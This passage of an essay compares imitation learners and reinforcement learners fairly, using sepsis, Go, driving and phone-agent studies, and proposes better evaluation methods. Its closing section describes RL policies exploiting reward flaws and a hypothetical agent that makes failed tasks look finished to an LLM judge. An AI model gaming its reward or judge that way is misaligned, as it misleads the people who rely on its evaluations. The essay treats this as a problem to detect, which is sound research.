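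The result weakens the case that agreement with OVISS caused better survival. Hospitals that start vasopressin promptly may also give antibiotics sooner, for instance, which could explain the better survival. But the trial compared general thresholds, so a policy that picked the right moment to start vasopressin for each patient could still help.

A trial reported in *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (2026) is similarly relevant to the AI Clinician, which had recommended less fluid and more vasopressors on average. Patients who received restricted fluids and early vasopressors spent a median of 76 of the following 90 days alive and out of hospital, the same as those who received more fluid and later vasopressors. Fewer of them had fluid in the lungs as an adverse event (0.6% against 5.0%). The trial studied emergency patients in septic shock, whereas the AI Clinician's patients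 were in intensive care and many did not have shock.

Other researchers have tested how RL advice affects doctors' decisions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios with suggestions from the AI Clinician. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) had experts rate the treatments on a grid of possible doses and counted the highest-rated one as optimal. A dose that the original doctor didn't choose can score well under such ratings, but they rely on expert opinion and do not measure survival.

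HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the OVISS researchers plan to use their model in real clinical settings. If they randomly assigned patients to care with or without its advice, they could also measure outcomes in cases where the model and the doctors disagree, which importance sampling leaves out.

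## How to compare an imitator with a reinforcement learner fairly

A similarity score can differ from success at the task for four reasons: good alternatives to the expert's actions earn no credit, the tests cover only the expert's states, the expert's own mistakes set a ceiling, and the training objective may be aligned with the score. The table shows how these reasons apply to the cases so far.

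| Case | Similarity score | Outcome score | Did the ranking reverse? | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery: imitation and three forms of RL | mAP for the surgeon's next action | None | Unknown | None shown |
| Go: human-trained and self-taught networks | Match with professional moves | Games won | Yes | Expert ceiling, alignment, perhaps alternatives |
| Chess: Maia and Leela | Match with amateur moves | Playing strength | Yes, but Maia's purpose was prediction | Expert ceiling, alignment |
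| Diplomacy: self-play with and without human data | Match with human orders | Score among human-like players | No | None needed |
| Driving: nuPlan planners | Distance from the human's path | Simulated driving | Yes, but no planner used RL | Alternatives, expert's states |
| Driving: one model, before and after preference tuning | Distance from the best-rated path | Human ratings of nearby paths | Yes, by a small margin | Unclear |
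| Phone agents: imitation, then RL | Match with recorded steps | Tasks finished | No, RL improved both | Alignment, in favour of RL |
| Simulated control: cloning and RL-based imitation | Action error | Task reward | Yes | Alignment |
| Sepsis: RL and doctors | Agreement with doctors | Estimated survival | Unknown | Too few matching records |

The bias against reinforcement learners is clearest in Go and in the simulated control tasks, although search may explain part of the self-taught Go program's lead. The nuPlan results show only that the similarity score is weak, since none of the misranked planners was trained by reinforcement learning. The surgical and sepsis studies had no reliable outcome score, so they can't show a bias or a misranking.

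### Scoring one expert against another

A match rate of 50% is poor if experts nearly always agree with each other, but good if they seldom do. Researchers can measure how often experts agree by showing the recorded states to other experts and scoring their choices the same way they score a policy's.

If experts split 50/30/20 among three actions, for example, a second expert matches the first 38% of the time, while a policy that always picks the most common action matches 50% of the time. The second expert's score is the standard for competent work. A clone can raise its score from 38% to 50% just by learning which action is most common, but this improves the policy only if that action is also the better one.

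Doctors can disagree widely. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, doctors without AI advice made 225 decisions about six patients, with 14 to 16 options for each patient. They chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per patient. That average is consistent with a rate of agreement anywhere from about 11%, if the choices were evenly spread, to 67%, if nearly everyone chose the same treatment. The researchers chose complex cases, so doctors probably agree more often about ordinary ones.

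For doses, the equivalent measure is the distance between experts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, compared insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with those set by an expert panel:

| Source of the dose | Average distance from the panel (insulin units) |
|---|---|
| Senior doctors | 0.95 |
| RL system | 1.18 |
| Intermediate doctors | 1.27 |
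| Junior doctors | 1.46 |

Even senior doctors were 0.95 units away, so only 0.23 of the RL system's 1.18 units needs explaining. The system had trained partly on doctors' doses, so a policy trained only on patients' results might have been further away.

The maximum match rate also depends on the situation. The imitation model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* matched 55.7% of all human moves but 86.9% of pawn promotions. A departure from the human move is therefore more suspicious in a promotion than in a typical position. Researchers can use the best model's match rate as a lower bound on the maximum without asking a second expert.

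Collecting second opinions is fairly easy because nobody has to carry out the actions. But second opinions aren't enough to tell whether a particular mismatch is sound. Two experts may make the same mistake, and a policy that agrees with them as often as they agree with each other may still fail badly where it differs from them.

### Rating mismatches without knowing their source

To find out which mismatches are sound, researchers can ask experts to judge a sample of them blind, as surgeons could do with the rejected surgical predictions. If a policy matches the recording in a share M of cases and the experts accept a share q of its mismatches, then

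$$\text{share of valid actions} = M + (1 - M)\,q$$

The second term estimates what Yang and colleagues call the off-demo validity mass, here for the policy's preferred action.

*CoCo-Agent* (2024), a paper on a phone agent, examined 500 of the agent's actions and found that 118 differed from the recording. The paper judged that 64 of the 118 were consistent with the user's goal and that 25 of the 64 would also lead to a similar next screen.

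| Actions counted as valid | Number out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matches only | 382 | 76.4% |
| Matches, and mismatches that lead to a similar screen | 407 | 81.4% |
| Matches, and mismatches consistent with the goal | 446 | 89.2% |

The match score therefore undercounted valid actions by 5 to 12.8 percentage points, depending on the standard. The developers judged their own agent, and the paper does not describe blinding, so they may have been generous.

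Raters also make mistakes. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 doctors to treat a mannequin in a simulated ward and showed them recommendations labelled as coming from an AI system. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations but also 29% of the safe ones. They therefore let through 17% of unsafe recommendations and 71% of safe ones. If raters with the same error rates accepted a share a of a policy's mismatches, the true share of safe ones, v, would follow from

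$$a = 0.71\,v + 0.17\,(1 - v) \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad v = \frac{a - 0.17}{0.54}$$

If raters accepted half of the mismatched actions, about 61% would actually be safe. Correcting for rater errors also widens the margin of error, from 7 to 13 percentage points with 200 rated mismatches. Researchers would have to measure the two error rates for their own raters by including some actions already known to be good or bad. The unsafe doses in this experiment were extreme, so raters would probably miss more of the subtler errors.

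Seeing a proposal can also change a rater's opinion. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors who saw an AI suggestion prescribed fluid at rates that differed on average by 90 millilitres an hour from those of doctors who saw none. The five experts in the sepsis study avoided this problem by rating every option for each patient without seeing the AI system's output. This took more than 400 ratings for six patients, but researchers can reuse them for any policy. The experts rated at least three treatments per patient as likely to help, so a match score based on a single treatment would have counted at least two reasonable ones as wrong.

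Blind ratings can agree with a similarity score. When Wang and colleagues' panel rated the insulin plans blind, it again ranked senior doctors' plans slightly above the RL system's, and the RL system's above those of intermediate and junior doctors. Wang and colleagues also compared the RL system's plans with those of patients' own doctors. Experts preferred the RL system's plan 64.2% of the time, and 65.8% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later.

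Ratings of single actions can't show whether a series of reasonable choices completes a task. *Android in the Wild* (2023), which introduced a dataset of phone recordings, therefore also used human observers to judge whole attempts. An attempt passed only if every action was correct and the agent reached the goal. More attempts usually passed this test than matched the recording throughout, because many tasks had several valid routes. But watching an agent live takes constant attention, and observers make mistakes. Experts may also reject an action that is better than anything they would have done, as professionals might once have rejected some of AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences.

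### Training each method on both objectives

A clone trained to repeat the expert and a reinforcement learner trained to finish the task differ in both method and objective. To separate the two effects, researchers can train each method on each objective. RL can use a reward for matching, as it did in the surgical and phone experiments. Imitation can aim at the outcome by copying only successful attempts, including the policy's own if the expert hardly ever fails. Suppose the four policies get these scores:

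| Method | Objective | Match rate | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Repeat the expert | 70% | 50% |
| RL | Repeat the expert | 66% | 48% |
| Imitation | Finish the task | 60% | 62% |
| RL | Finish the task | 52% | 70% |

The usual comparison uses only the top and bottom rows, where the match rates differ by 18 points. Changing only the method lowers the match rate by 4 or 8 points (6 on average). Changing only the objective lowers it by 10 or 14 points (12 on average), so two thirds of the gap comes from the objective. If RL just learned badly, it would also trail imitation when both were trained to finish the task.

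Boels and colleagues trained both methods to match the surgeon and reported only a match score, so the surgical comparison covers only half of the rows and one of the two scores.

The same design would help when the test favours RL. In *ALPACA* (2026), a simulator of treatment for Alzheimer's disease, RL policies earned more reward than a policy cloned from clinicians, which did better than no treatment. The paper presents both results as support for the simulator's clinical plausibility. The clone's advantage over no treatment is the better evidence, because the clone had learned from clinicians, whereas policies trained to maximise a simulator's reward would probably beat a clone there even if the simulator were unrealistic. A test in a second simulator, built from other patients' data, would show how much of the RL policies' lead carries over.

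This design needs twice as many trained policies, all tuned with equal effort. It also needs a usable outcome reward, which recordings of surgery do not provide. If both scores omit the same thing, such as a patient's pain, no combination of training objectives will reveal the omission.

### Testing in states that no demonstration reached

Tests on recorded states can't show how a policy deals with its own mistakes. DAgger trains a policy by having an expert label the states that the learner reaches, and the same kind of labelling could also be used to test a policy. The expert can be a person or a program. Ross and colleagues used a person for a racing game and a planning program for Super Mario Bros. Unlike a person, who soon gets tired, a program can label as many states as needed.

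*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes an expert who judges whether the learner's action was right and, if it wasn't, says what the learner should have done. DAgger trains on the expert's preferred action. A test should use the expert's judgement of whether the action was right, because scoring the policy against the preferred action would again penalise valid alternatives.

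This kind of test also gives a simpler guarantee than a match score on recordings. Let e be the average share of invalid actions in the states that the policy itself visits. If a task of H steps can fail only after an invalid action, the success rate J satisfies

$$J \ge 1 - H \cdot e$$

With 20 steps and 1% invalid actions, the policy succeeds at least 80% of the time. The test uses the states the policy visits, so this bound, unlike the earlier one, does not depend on the mismatch between visited and recorded states.

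In a simulator, researchers can replace the expert's opinion with a measurement. They save a state, try the policy's action, and let the expert or a program finish the task. Then they return to the saved state and do the same with the expert's action. If Q is the expected total cost from that point on, the cost of departing from the expert is

$$\Delta = Q(s, a_{\text{policy}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{expert}})$$

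A value of zero or less means the policy chose a valid alternative, and a positive value measures how serious its mistake was. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) notes that judging actions by their later cost lets a learner improve on an imperfect expert. It applies this idea to agents that run a business, restarting them from states saved in the morning and measuring profit.

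Small differences take many attempts to detect. To distinguish a 90% success rate from 85%, researchers would need about 680 attempts from each branch for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The method can also undervalue a plan that the expert can't continue. If a robot starts pushing a can and the expert takes over by lifting it, the test doesn't measure whether pushing would have worked. Also letting the policy finish its own plan would solve this, but it would require another set of attempts.

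Tests in new states can also favour RL because a reinforcement learner may have practised recovering from thousands of mistakes that the demonstrations never contained. *Physical AI* recommends checking whether data coverage, training choices or changes in conditions caused an imitation failure before blaming supervised learning. A fairer comparison would give the clone expert labels for a similar range of states. Driving researchers can test recovery with fewer resources by using pseudo-simulation, which starts planners beside the recorded path, but only from positions prepared in advance.

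### Faults in outcome scores

An RL policy may raise its reward in ways its designers did not intend, as some self-play drivers did at traffic-light stop lines. If researchers then test the policy with the same reward, the unintended behavior raises its score again.

Even deciding whether a task succeeded can be difficult. According to *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), rules that check the result of a computer task are accurate but hard to extend to varied, open-ended tasks. A rule can also reject a valid result, for instance when the agent saves a report in a suitable folder that the rule doesn't check. Language models can judge a wider range of tasks, but *ProRe* (2025) reports that they perform poorly when they see only the agent's record of what it did. For example, a screenshot of a "Save" button doesn't prove that the file exists.

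An unreliable judge can reverse a ranking if one policy has learned to exploit it. Suppose a judge correctly accepts 95% of successful attempts. It also accepts 10% of a clone's failures and 30% of an RL agent's, because the agent trained on this judge's verdicts and learned to make failures look finished:

| Policy | True success | Success according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 55% | 57% |
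| RL agent | 50% | 63% |

A final test should therefore use a judge that neither policy trained on, and people should check some of the attempts. Judges can also inspect the computer themselves, but each check takes time. *VeriCUA* (2026) trained a system to decide what to check and when to stop. With its help, a judge with one billion parameters outperformed much larger models that were given instructions but no such training.

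Rare harms are a harder problem because an ordinary trial may not record any. Wang and colleagues tested their insulin system on 16 patients for five days, and nobody had severe low blood sugar. If the true risk were 17% per patient, a trial of that size would still have about a 5% chance of recording no cases. Average blood sugar, an outcome that matters to patients, fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. But the trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether doctors or an imitation policy would have done as well.

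Guan and colleagues recommend that driving researchers report open-loop and closed-loop results side by side, as well as results on rare situations and an analysis of failures. They want separate columns for different kinds of evidence instead of a single "best method" column. They also warn that training on a reward can overfit a policy to a metric's thresholds.

Reporting both kinds of score also helps researchers decide which actions to examine. If RL raises a policy's outcome score but lowers its similarity to the expert, the policy may be doing the task better or exploiting a flaw in the outcome score, such as the PDM Score's lack of a rule about stop signs. Researchers can find out which by looking at the situations where the policy's actions differ most from the expert's.
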